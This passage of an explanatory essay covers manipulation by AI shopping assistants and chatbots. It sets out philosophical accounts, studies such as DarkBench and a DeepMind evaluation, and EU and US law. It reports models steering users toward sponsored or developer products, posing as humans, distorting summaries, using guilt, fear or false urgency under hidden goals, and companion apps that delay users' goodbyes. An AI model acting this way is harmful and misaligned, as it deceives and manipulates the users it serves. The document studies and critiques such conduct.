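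When the accounts disagree, it may help to ask what is objectionable about an influence before arguing about what to call it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this suggestion to the philosopher Anne Barnhill. A hidden slant, bad timing and a lazy assumption need different remedies, whether or not each counts as manipulation.

### Choices people stand by

A customer who is still glad of a purchase after learning how the shop steered her may nevertheless object to the steering. A runner can love her shoes, for example, and still resent the false claim that only two pairs were left. Most readers who had kept an e-book still wanted it after the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, but that doesn't show that those readers approved of the promotion.

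Manipulation can serve a person's own goals. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend may be right to do this, though it would be better to help her without manipulation if he could. If she thanks him later, that would be evidence that he did more good than harm, but he would still have manipulated her rather than given her honest advice.

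Approval is especially weak evidence when the influence may have produced it, as with the runner whose shop taught her to want limited editions. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests also asking people beforehand what they want. Meta could ask users how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and take the answer into account. A shop could ask the runner in January how much she wants to spend on shoes that year, and in December ask whether she approves of any change.

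If a customer says in January that she means to spend $150 at a shop, then spends $600 and regrets it, there is reason to question how the shop influenced her. Regret alone doesn't prove manipulation, though, because an honest recommendation can also disappoint. If she is happy with the $600, her needs may have changed, perhaps because she took up marathons, or the shop may have changed what she wants. The shop also has little incentive to hold her to her original budget, because it profits from the extra $450.

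### Influence that works in the open

Openness, another possible criterion, doesn't rule out manipulation, though sellers like it because labels are cheap. Labels did little to stop the e-book chatbot from selling sponsored books. Recognising guilt doesn't make it go away, and Noggle points out that someone may know that another person is tempting her or playing on her emotions and still give in.

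People can also know about only part of an influence. Carroll and colleagues note that a user may not know how a system decides, how its developers trained it, or even that it is operating, and that it is unclear which kinds of ignorance make an influence covert. The woman who gets the discount knows that it is an advertisement, but she may not know that the shop sent it at that moment because of her mood. A "Sponsored" label would be accurate but would omit the reason for the timing, which is what she would object to.

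The same paper classifies an influence as persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully agrees to it, and as coercion if the person knows about it but doesn't agree. Coercion seems too strong a word for the second case. A user who resents a companion app's pleading but stays for another minute could have closed the app, so "open manipulation" would describe the pleading better.

Secrecy doesn't prove manipulation either. A shop that removes a dangerous charger from its search results influences customers without their knowledge, but it also protects them. Openness is still valuable because it gives people a chance to resist. It can work well when it is specific, as it did when Smith and colleagues marked the manipulative passages in a conversation.

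### Software without intentions

Suppose a shop's software tries thousands of messages and keeps whichever sells most. It ends up with "Only two left!", although nobody programmed it to create false urgency. A salesman who deliberately created false urgency would be manipulating people, but the software may have no intentions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to classify software that misleads customers without anyone intending it to. Philosophers can drop the requirement of intention, or keep it and accept that the software doesn't manipulate anyone. They can also say that it manipulates in a looser sense, or that it is manipulative because its designers took too little care to prevent misleading messages. The carelessness account easily counts the software as manipulative, since it selects messages only for sales, whether or not they are true. Noggle's 1996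 account, by contrast, requires someone to intend to lead the customer astray.

Whichever answer is right, the customer has still bought shoes in a hurry for no good reason. The answers matter more for blame. If the company reads its test results, sees that the winning message is false and keeps using it, someone at the company now has the intention that the software lacked. A company that never looks at the results is still careless, though it may not be guilty of deliberate manipulation.

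Carroll and colleagues say a system intends to influence someone if its behaviour can be understood as the result of planning or reasoning about how that influence serves its objective. This definition doesn't require the system to have a mind. They stress that designers remain responsible for what their systems do.

The retraining test that Kasirzadeh and Evans proposed for recommenders could also help reveal such intent in an assistant. Suppose an assistant mentions scarcity in 40% of its conversations, and researchers retrain it with simulated customers who ignore such messages. If the rate falls to 2%, the assistant was probably mentioning scarcity because doing so sold shoes. If it stays at 40%, the assistant may just have copied a phrase common in advertisements.

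### From the concept to a measurement

Besides intent, Carroll and colleagues consider incentives, covertness and harm, and find problems with measuring each.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward in training. To find such an incentive, researchers can draw a diagram with arrows from the system's actions to its reward and check whether any route passes through a person's beliefs or tastes. For the shop that taught a runner to want limited editions, the route goes from the shoes it shows her, through her tastes, to her later purchases. But a system may not act on an incentive, for example because it has too little data, and it might also behave manipulatively by accident. The diagram can therefore help researchers decide where to look for manipulation, but it can't confirm whether any has happened.

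Researchers can measure covertness by asking people whether they knew what the system was doing, but the question itself may lead them to say yes, and they may be wrong about how the system works. Researchers could instead test whether people can predict what the system will do. A shopper who correctly predicts that an assistant will favour the sponsored shoe understands something important about it, even if she cannot explain the software.

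To judge whether an AI system has harmed someone, researchers have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Not every change in a person is harmful. An automated maths tutor, for example, is meant to change what its students believe. Researchers therefore have to decide which changes are bad, and people with different values will decide differently. Carroll and colleagues conclude that without an agreed definition of manipulation or reliable ways to measure it, nobody can rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people.

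### Scoring what models write

Tests of chatbots avoid some of these problems by looking for particular behaviours. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of behaviour that it classifies as dark patterns. Three of those models judged all 9,240 replies, including their own. The table shows how often they found each behaviour.

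| Behaviour | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the meaning of a text when asked to summarise or rephrase it | 79% | 52%, 94% |
| Trying to build a friendship with the user | 77% | 41%, 97% |
| Producing harmful content | 55% | 15%, 86% |
| Presenting itself as a person or other non-chatbot | 35% | 1%, 76% |
| Favouring the developer's own company or products | 29% | 1%, 64% |
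| Dishonestly reinforcing the user's views | 13% | 1%, 32% |

The overall average was 48%, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowest at 30% and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B highest at 61%. Developers have since replaced these models. The prompts were meant to provoke bad behaviour, so the figures don't show how often ordinary users encounter it. Kran and colleagues couldn't systematically test the models with the private instructions that companies add to their chatbots, and those instructions might make the behaviour more or less common.

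Several of the behaviours match the philosophical accounts poorly. A model that writes a harmful text because a user asked for it may be dangerous, but it isn't manipulating that user. A poor summary may be an unintended error. The result most relevant to shopping is favouritism towards the developer, which reached 64% for GPT-4 and was 1% for Mistral 7B. Kran and colleagues conclude that some models are explicitly designed to favour their developers' products, but the replies can't show that, because the favouritism could also come from the text the models were trained on.

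The judging was also biased. Google's Gemini rated favouritism by Gemini models as less deceptive than the OpenAI and Anthropic judges did. Using three judges makes this bias easier to spot but doesn't remove it from the average.

### Measuring the attempt and the effect

Testing an AI system's replies alone can't show whether they influence anybody. In Google DeepMind's 2026 evaluation, Akbulut and colleagues therefore measured attempts at manipulation and their effects separately. They use "process harm" for the harm of trying to subvert someone's reasoning, which occurs even if the attempt fails, and "outcome harm" for the harm of what that person then believes or does.

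The evaluation's nine studies had 10,101 participants in all and covered public policy as well as the investments and supplements described earlier. About a third read slanted cards. Another third talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive them or invent facts. The rest talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal and was instructed to use manipulative tactics.

A language model then checked the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the one given only a hidden goal. So a company can get some manipulative replies just by giving a chatbot a hidden goal.

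The chatbot explicitly told to manipulate used the tactics more than three times as often, but the two chatbots didn't differ significantly in how much they influenced people's views on policy or their willingness to act on them. Both had more influence than the cards on most measures. For investments, the instruction to manipulate helped strengthen views people already held, but it didn't significantly increase the number who switched sides or invested their bonus. Supplements were the only topic where it led significantly more people to switch. A developer that counted tactics would have concluded that one chatbot was much more dangerous, even though there was often no clear difference in their effects.

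Some tactics may backfire. Appeals to guilt and fear correlated with less change in people's views and actions, while disparaging others and sowing doubt about people's surroundings correlated with more change in their views. These are only correlations, and the chatbot may have used guilt and fear when someone was already resisting. The researchers also didn't correct for the number of comparisons.

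Counting tactics from a list can mistake good advice for manipulation. Noggle argues that no kind of influence is manipulative in itself, because the same appeal to emotion can mislead people or help them see what matters. For example, a good adviser would give a true warning that a cheap charger has caused fires, even though it appeals to fear. The list can also miss subtler methods. In the e-book experiments, the chatbot did best when it hedged about rival books or described them flatly, and neither method is among the eight tactics.

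The measure of effect has the opposite weakness, because it includes people whom the chatbot convinced with good arguments. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this by calling it persuasive rather than manipulative efficacy. Smith and colleagues' measure has the same problem, because they define manipulation as covert steering towards a hidden objective but measure it by how far people's beliefs move. Researchers could instead compare a chatbot that gives all the relevant facts with one that has the same goal but may leave facts out or play on emotions. Any extra influence of the second chatbot would be a better estimate of what manipulation adds.

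Results from one country or topic may not apply to another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the chatbot was most effective on investments and least on supplements. The researchers also couldn't ethically cause participants serious harm, so they invented the funds and supplements and put only small bonuses at stake. Someone who changed her mind about an invented fund was certainly influenced, but the study can't show whether similar advice about a real fund would have cost her money.

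## Laws and other protections, and whether they work

Legislators have had to restrict manipulation without an agreed definition of it. European law uses several overlapping rules, each with its own test of what counts as unfair. American law relies more on a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, which regulators apply case by case.

### What EU law already forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques. It also prohibits systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A regulator doesn't have to prove that the company intended this result, because the article covers the effect of a technique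 as well as its objective. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Few purchases do significant harm. The chatbot that sold sponsored e-books changed many people's choices, but buying a less preferred book does little harm. The assistants that recommended payday loans to people in serious financial trouble come closer to significant harm, because they might leave borrowers with debts they can't repay. Even then, a regulator would have to show that the assistant had distorted the borrower's decision and not merely given poor advice. The Act's preamble also says that ordinary advertising isn't in itself harmful manipulation if it complies with other laws.

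The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers any trader selling to consumers in the EU. It prohibits misleading and aggressive practices before, during and after a sale. Its blacklist names practices that are always illegal, such as hiding that a seller paid for a higher place in search results. For most other practices, a regulator has to show that the practice would probably lead an average consumer to a decision she wouldn't otherwise make. If an assistant recommends an airline's expensive flight and conceals the commission the airline pays, that might well be illegal under this test.

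Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that the ban applies only to platforms, so it covers a marketplace but not a shop that sells its own stock, and that it excludes anything already covered by the 2005 directive or the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because anyone could buy its blue checkmark, which misled people about whether X had verified an account.

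These laws have not made deceptive design rare. *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, from the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), cites a 2022 study that found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the most popular websites and apps in the EU. Some of those patterns may have been mild or legal, so the figure doesn't measure how many broke the law. But the directive was 17 years old by then and evidently hadn't deterred many designers. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) argues that existing law often forbids such designs, but that they spread anyway because regulators have to establish unfairness through complex legal assessments.

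### A new blacklist

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive with a regulation, the *Digital Fairness Act*. Its explanatory text gives two main reasons. The directive predates personalisation, influencer marketing and in-app purchases, and 27 countries have each written it into national law in their own way. A regulation would apply directly everywhere in the EU and let the Commission enforce the rules itself in large cross-border cases, which it can't do with a directive.

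The Commission says more than 80% of popular shopping sites and apps use manipulative marketing, which costs consumers €10.3 billion a year, according to *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics* (Kitson, 2026). Its impact assessment estimates that the act could save consumers €13.7 billion a year, or about €30 for each person in the EU. The savings figure includes the value of people's lost time, as Domínguez de Olazábal notes, which is probably why it exceeds the cost figure. Any such estimate depends on guesses about what people would have bought without the manipulation.

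Article 10 would prohibit all traders from designing online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. This would close the gap for shops that aren't platforms. A blacklist would also ban certain designs in all circumstances. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that there are ten, including false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, adds designs that present refusing an offer as the wrong choice.

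A blacklist makes a regulator's work much easier. If a shoe shop says "only two left" when it has plenty in stock, the regulator only has to check the message against the stock, without proving that anyone bought shoes because of the message. The list helps less with a chatbot that warns about the drawbacks of every shoe except the sponsored one. Each sentence may be true, so a regulator would have to rely on the general ban and show that the slant was likely to mislead.

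Under the EU Digital Fairness Act, the European Commission could add designs to the list of banned practices without a new law. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power but want it to cover the whole list, not just the digital practices. Despite its title, the Act would also apply to sales in physical shops.

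### Profiles and "reasonable certainty"

Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling when the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor. It would also ban such advertising when it uses sensitive data as the GDPR defines it, which includes race, religion, health and sexual orientation. Platforms already face similar bans under the Digital Services Act, so the change would mainly affect other traders.

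Article 13 would ban a personalised price only if it relies on profiling, is reasonably likely to cause harm, and is offered to someone the trader knows with reasonable certainty to be a minor or vulnerable. Ana, the runner who would pay $140 for shoes because she has a race on Saturday, is neither, so a shop could still charge her more than Beth. Existing EU law would require the shop to tell her that software had personalised the price.

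Under both articles, traders don't have to process extra data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog concludes that this, together with the certainty threshold, makes the bans narrower than the headlines suggest. A shop's software could learn that people who browse at 3 a.m. accept higher prices without anybody labelling those customers as distressed, and the shop might then truthfully say it didn't know they were.

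The Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment went further and included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits any vulnerability. Article 12 doesn't contain that ban, although some press summaries describe the Act as if it did. The discount sent to a woman on the night her relationship ended would therefore probably be legal under that article if she is an adult and the shop used no sensitive data. A regulator could still call it an aggressive practice under the general rules.

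The proposal would also give those general rules a new test of vulnerability. The 2005 directive refers to infirmity, age and credulity. The proposal would add any misfortune or circumstance grave enough "to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues approve of recognising that a person's situation can make them vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that ordinary tiredness, loneliness or money trouble can change how people respond to sales pressure but may not be grave enough to count.

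Technology companies object to the same words for the opposite reason. In *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026), the technology trade association CCIA Europe argues that a company expected to foresee addiction or financial distress may have to monitor its customers to detect them, which conflicts with the GDPR's principle of collecting as little data as possible. The exemption from processing extra data largely resolves this objection for Articles 12 and 13. The objection is more reasonable for the general test, though a shop can avoid many of these problems by not adapting its sales pressure to individuals.

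### An off switch

Article 17 would require companies to let people turn off features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, certain interactions with AI, and streaks that reward daily visits. The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, so a companion app's reply that delays a user's goodbye could be unfair even if she never buys anything.

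The Commission considered requiring companies to leave these features off until a user turned them on. It rejected the idea partly because the requirement might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal calls the result a repeat of cookie banners, in which people have to keep protecting themselves from designs that companies test and profit from. Among people who supported EU action on addictive design in the Commission's consultation, 58% preferred such features off by default. These people chose to take part and already wanted regulation, so the figure is weak evidence of what the public as a whole prefers.

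The objection holds even without the survey, because a person has to notice that a feature is affecting her before she looks for the switch, and she may not feel pressured when an AI companion hints that it has one more thing to say. An off switch is still useful to someone who knows she watches too much. Domínguez de Olazábal also asks whether a company could defend an otherwise illegal design by pointing to its off switch, and wants the text to rule out that defense.

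### Agents that earn a commission

Article 26 would regulate software that can conclude contracts for a consumer. When she first uses a shopping agent, she would choose whether to approve every purchase, only purchases that meet her own criteria, or none. She might let it reorder batteries by itself but require approval for anything over €50. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the law firm William Fry, notes that the agent would also have to disclose any conflict of interest between its provider and the seller, such as payment for proposing the purchase, and get her approval whatever setting she chose.

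An agent funded by subscriptions could therefore buy the shoes on its own, while one that earns commissions would have to ask each time. Unlike a "Sponsored" label, this gives companies a commercial reason to avoid conflicts of interest. Dolejš reports that Christoph Busch, a law professor whose work the impact assessment cites, says the aim is to stop shopping agents from becoming "double agents".

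The approval requirement has weaknesses. A shopper who sees that the agent earns a commission on a €110 pair still doesn't know about the better €90 pair it left out. If every order comes with such a notice, she may approve the orders without reading it. An assistant that only gives advice and leaves her to place the order may not count as software that concludes contracts. Ads in an agent's outside tools could also escape the rule, because the tool's owner gets the commission and the agent's provider may receive nothing. Article 26 doesn't cover financial services, so it wouldn't apply to the payday loans.

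### Overlap, fines and what comes next

Business groups mainly object that the Act duplicates existing law. According to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission that current rules address these harms. CCIA Europe adds that several authorities would regulate similar practices under different laws, and that the EU should first enforce the rules it has. It also warns that a ban on repeatedly asking people to reconsider a choice could cover reminders to turn on extra login security.

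An exemption for security messages would easily fix the last problem. The complaint about overlapping authorities is stronger, since a consumer agency, a privacy regulator and the Commission could all pursue a company over the same screen. But the overlap with existing law partly supports the Act. If a practice is already illegal and still common, a clear ban and a larger fine might do more than another case under a vague standard.

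The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover in cases it handles itself. In cross-border cases that national authorities handle, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion worldwide and €5 billion in the affected countries, the maximum would be €6 billion in a Commission case and at least €200 million in a national one. The Commission could use its new power only for widespread infringements that affect consumers across much of the EU, so most cases would stay with national authorities.

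None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after the Act enters into force.

### American rules

The Federal Trade Commission enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A shopping assistant that doesn't disclose a commission could be deceptive, while one that exploits a customer's loneliness without making false claims would be harder to classify as either. The agency usually can't seek a fine for a first violation of the ban.

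The agency's biggest success against deceptive design relied on a narrower law about online subscriptions, which does allow fines. It accused Amazon of enrolling people in Prime without proper consent and making it hard to cancel. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds. That December, Instacart agreed to refund $60 million over allegations that included advertising "free delivery" while charging other fees. In each case, millions of people saw the same screens and claims, which are much easier to present in court than a sales pitch that a chatbot writes anew for each customer.

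Since November 2025, New York has required any company that uses a consumer's personal data to set a price by algorithm to state: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." The state's attorney general can seek up to $1,000 per violation. The law doesn't limit the price or require the company to reveal what anyone else pays. In the running-shoe example, Ana would see the same notice with her $130 price as Beth would with her $100 price, though the shop would have charged both of them $110 without their data. The notice might prompt Ana to look elsewhere, but it might also make Beth walk away from a good deal.

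State laws on chatbots mostly concern safety rather than selling. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to remind minors to take breaks but doesn't regulate advertising. Since May 2025, Utah has required mental health chatbots to label advertisements and disclose sponsorship, and has barred their operators from using what a person types to choose which products to advertise to her. That rule would stop a therapy app from advertising sleeping pills to someone because she mentioned insomnia. People also tell general assistants about problems like insomnia, but the rule doesn't cover those assistants.

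### What the remedies achieve

The laws use a few remedies, and experiments have tested something close to each. The results below measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the remedies, but they show what each can change.

| Remedy | Result in a relevant test | A harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that marks manipulative passages as they appear | Beliefs changed 78% less | Bad advice that nobody paid for |
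| Keeping the sales pitch out of the assistant's descriptions | 26.8% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% | Sponsored items in the best places |
| Withholding personal data | Such data had added only 0.43 points to political persuasion | Pressure that works on everyone |
| Binding targets that outsiders check | Ads with racial variance above 10% fell from 18 of 18 to none | Skew in ordinary product ads |
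| Asking for a neutral table and the cheapest acceptable flight | Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% | Harm to people who don't know to ask |

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy and the one legislators use most. A plain label had little effect in the e-book experiment, but showing people a political chatbot's instructions roughly halved its influence. So a law that requires the word "Sponsored" may achieve much less than one that requires the assistant to reveal what the sponsor asked it to do. Disclosure also depends on the operator having something to disclose. If an assistant offers a woman beginners' shoes because of her name, no sponsor is involved and the operator may not know it happened.

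Separating advertising from advice directly addresses the sales pitch, which caused most of the e-book chatbot's effect. A law could require that payment never affect what the model writes, as OpenAI says is already the case in ChatGPT. Customers couldn't check this, so inspectors would need access to system prompts, training goals and payment records. The law would also have to cover the operator's own products, because a company can favour those without being paid by a sponsor.

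### Less data and more inspection

Limits on sensitive data help most when the harm comes from using that data, as when a seller uses it to set prices. They do less to limit persuasion, since a good sales pitch works almost as well without a profile of the buyer. They also don't stop a system from relying on other information that correlates with sex and race, as Facebook's ad delivery seems to. The GDPR's list of sensitive data doesn't include sex or age, so a ban based on that list would still let advertisers use both.

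Limits on data can also hurt shoppers, as they did in the Wayfair simulations. A shop that can't use a runner's returns from last month may keep showing her narrow shoes when she has wide feet. It would be better to limit what companies may do with data than to make them delete all of it. For example, a rule could let the shop use her returns to choose which shoes to show her, but not to set her price.

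Limits on the use of personal data also conflict with audits for discrimination. To find out whether an ad reaches Black and white users equally, an auditor has to know or estimate their race. A law that prevented anyone from handling such data would make discrimination harder to detect without making it less common. One solution is to let auditors use the data under strict controls while barring the advertising system from using it.

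Audits have the best record of changing a deployed system. The evidence is Meta's housing settlement, which combined measurement with a target, a reviewer and a court that could enforce the agreement. Without those, an audit may only generate bad press. Meta did much less about job ads, where it had acted voluntarily, and even the housing remedy made advertising more expensive.

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for independent audits every year and to give approved researchers access to data. The companies choose their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason not to be too critical. The European Commission fined X partly for obstructing researchers, so it seems willing to enforce access. Chatbots will be harder to audit than advertising, because conversations are private and the same question can get different answers.

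### Tools that work for the shopper

Shoppers can protect themselves without waiting for regulators. They can ask an assistant for a neutral table comparing products, use software that marks manipulative passages, or pay for an agent that takes no commission. These methods can work against tactics legislators have not anticipated. But they mostly help people who already suspect a problem, and an agent can compare only the products it can find.

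Large shops may also try to keep other companies' agents out. Amazon won a preliminary injunction against Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity, but a federal appeals court set it aside in August 2026. According to Legal 500, the court held, on the evidence before it, that under the American law on computer misuse, the user who directs the agent is the person accessing Amazon's systems. That makes it harder to treat such an agent as an intruder under that law. The ruling doesn't require shops to make their pages easy for agents to read, and shops can still write product descriptions that influence agents.

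Giving shoppers access to an AI agent doesn't ensure that it will act in their interest. If a company offers a free agent and earns commissions from sellers, the shopper has swapped the shop's conflict of interest for the company's. A subscription removes that conflict, but not the biases the model learned in training. It also means people with little money are less likely to have an agent that works only for them.

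### Stereotypes without a sale

Most of these protections don't cover the harm a stereotype can do when nobody buys anything. Regulators applying consumer law look for a distorted decision. If a girl sees only craft sets and comes to think that science isn't for her, she may not have made any decision they would recognise. An uncle who buys her a craft set has made a decision, but he may be happy with it.

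Equality law is better suited to this harm, but it also has gaps. The EU's 2004 directive on equal treatment of men and women in buying goods and services does not cover the content of advertising. The Dutch decision against Meta shows that a regulator can object to who sees an ad, but the case concerned job ads, where a missed opportunity is serious and the law is strict. American advertising rules are also strongest for housing, jobs and credit.

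Britain's advertising code is unusual because, since 2019, it has banned gender stereotypes that are likely to cause harm, whether or not the ad sells anything. However, the regulator examines the ad itself, not who sees it. A picture of a girl with a craft set breaks no rule, and neither does one of a boy with a microscope, but showing the first mainly to girls and the second mainly to boys creates a stereotype. A regulator can find that pattern only by comparing the ads that thousands of children see.

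A law could require large shops and platforms to make that comparison for children's products, where the harm is most plausible, and to justify large differences. The companies might be able to justify some differences, because interests do differ, but they would need evidence from showing some customers randomly chosen products. The toy shop would lose about 1% of its clicks by doing this, a small loss for learning whether the girls wanted the microscope.
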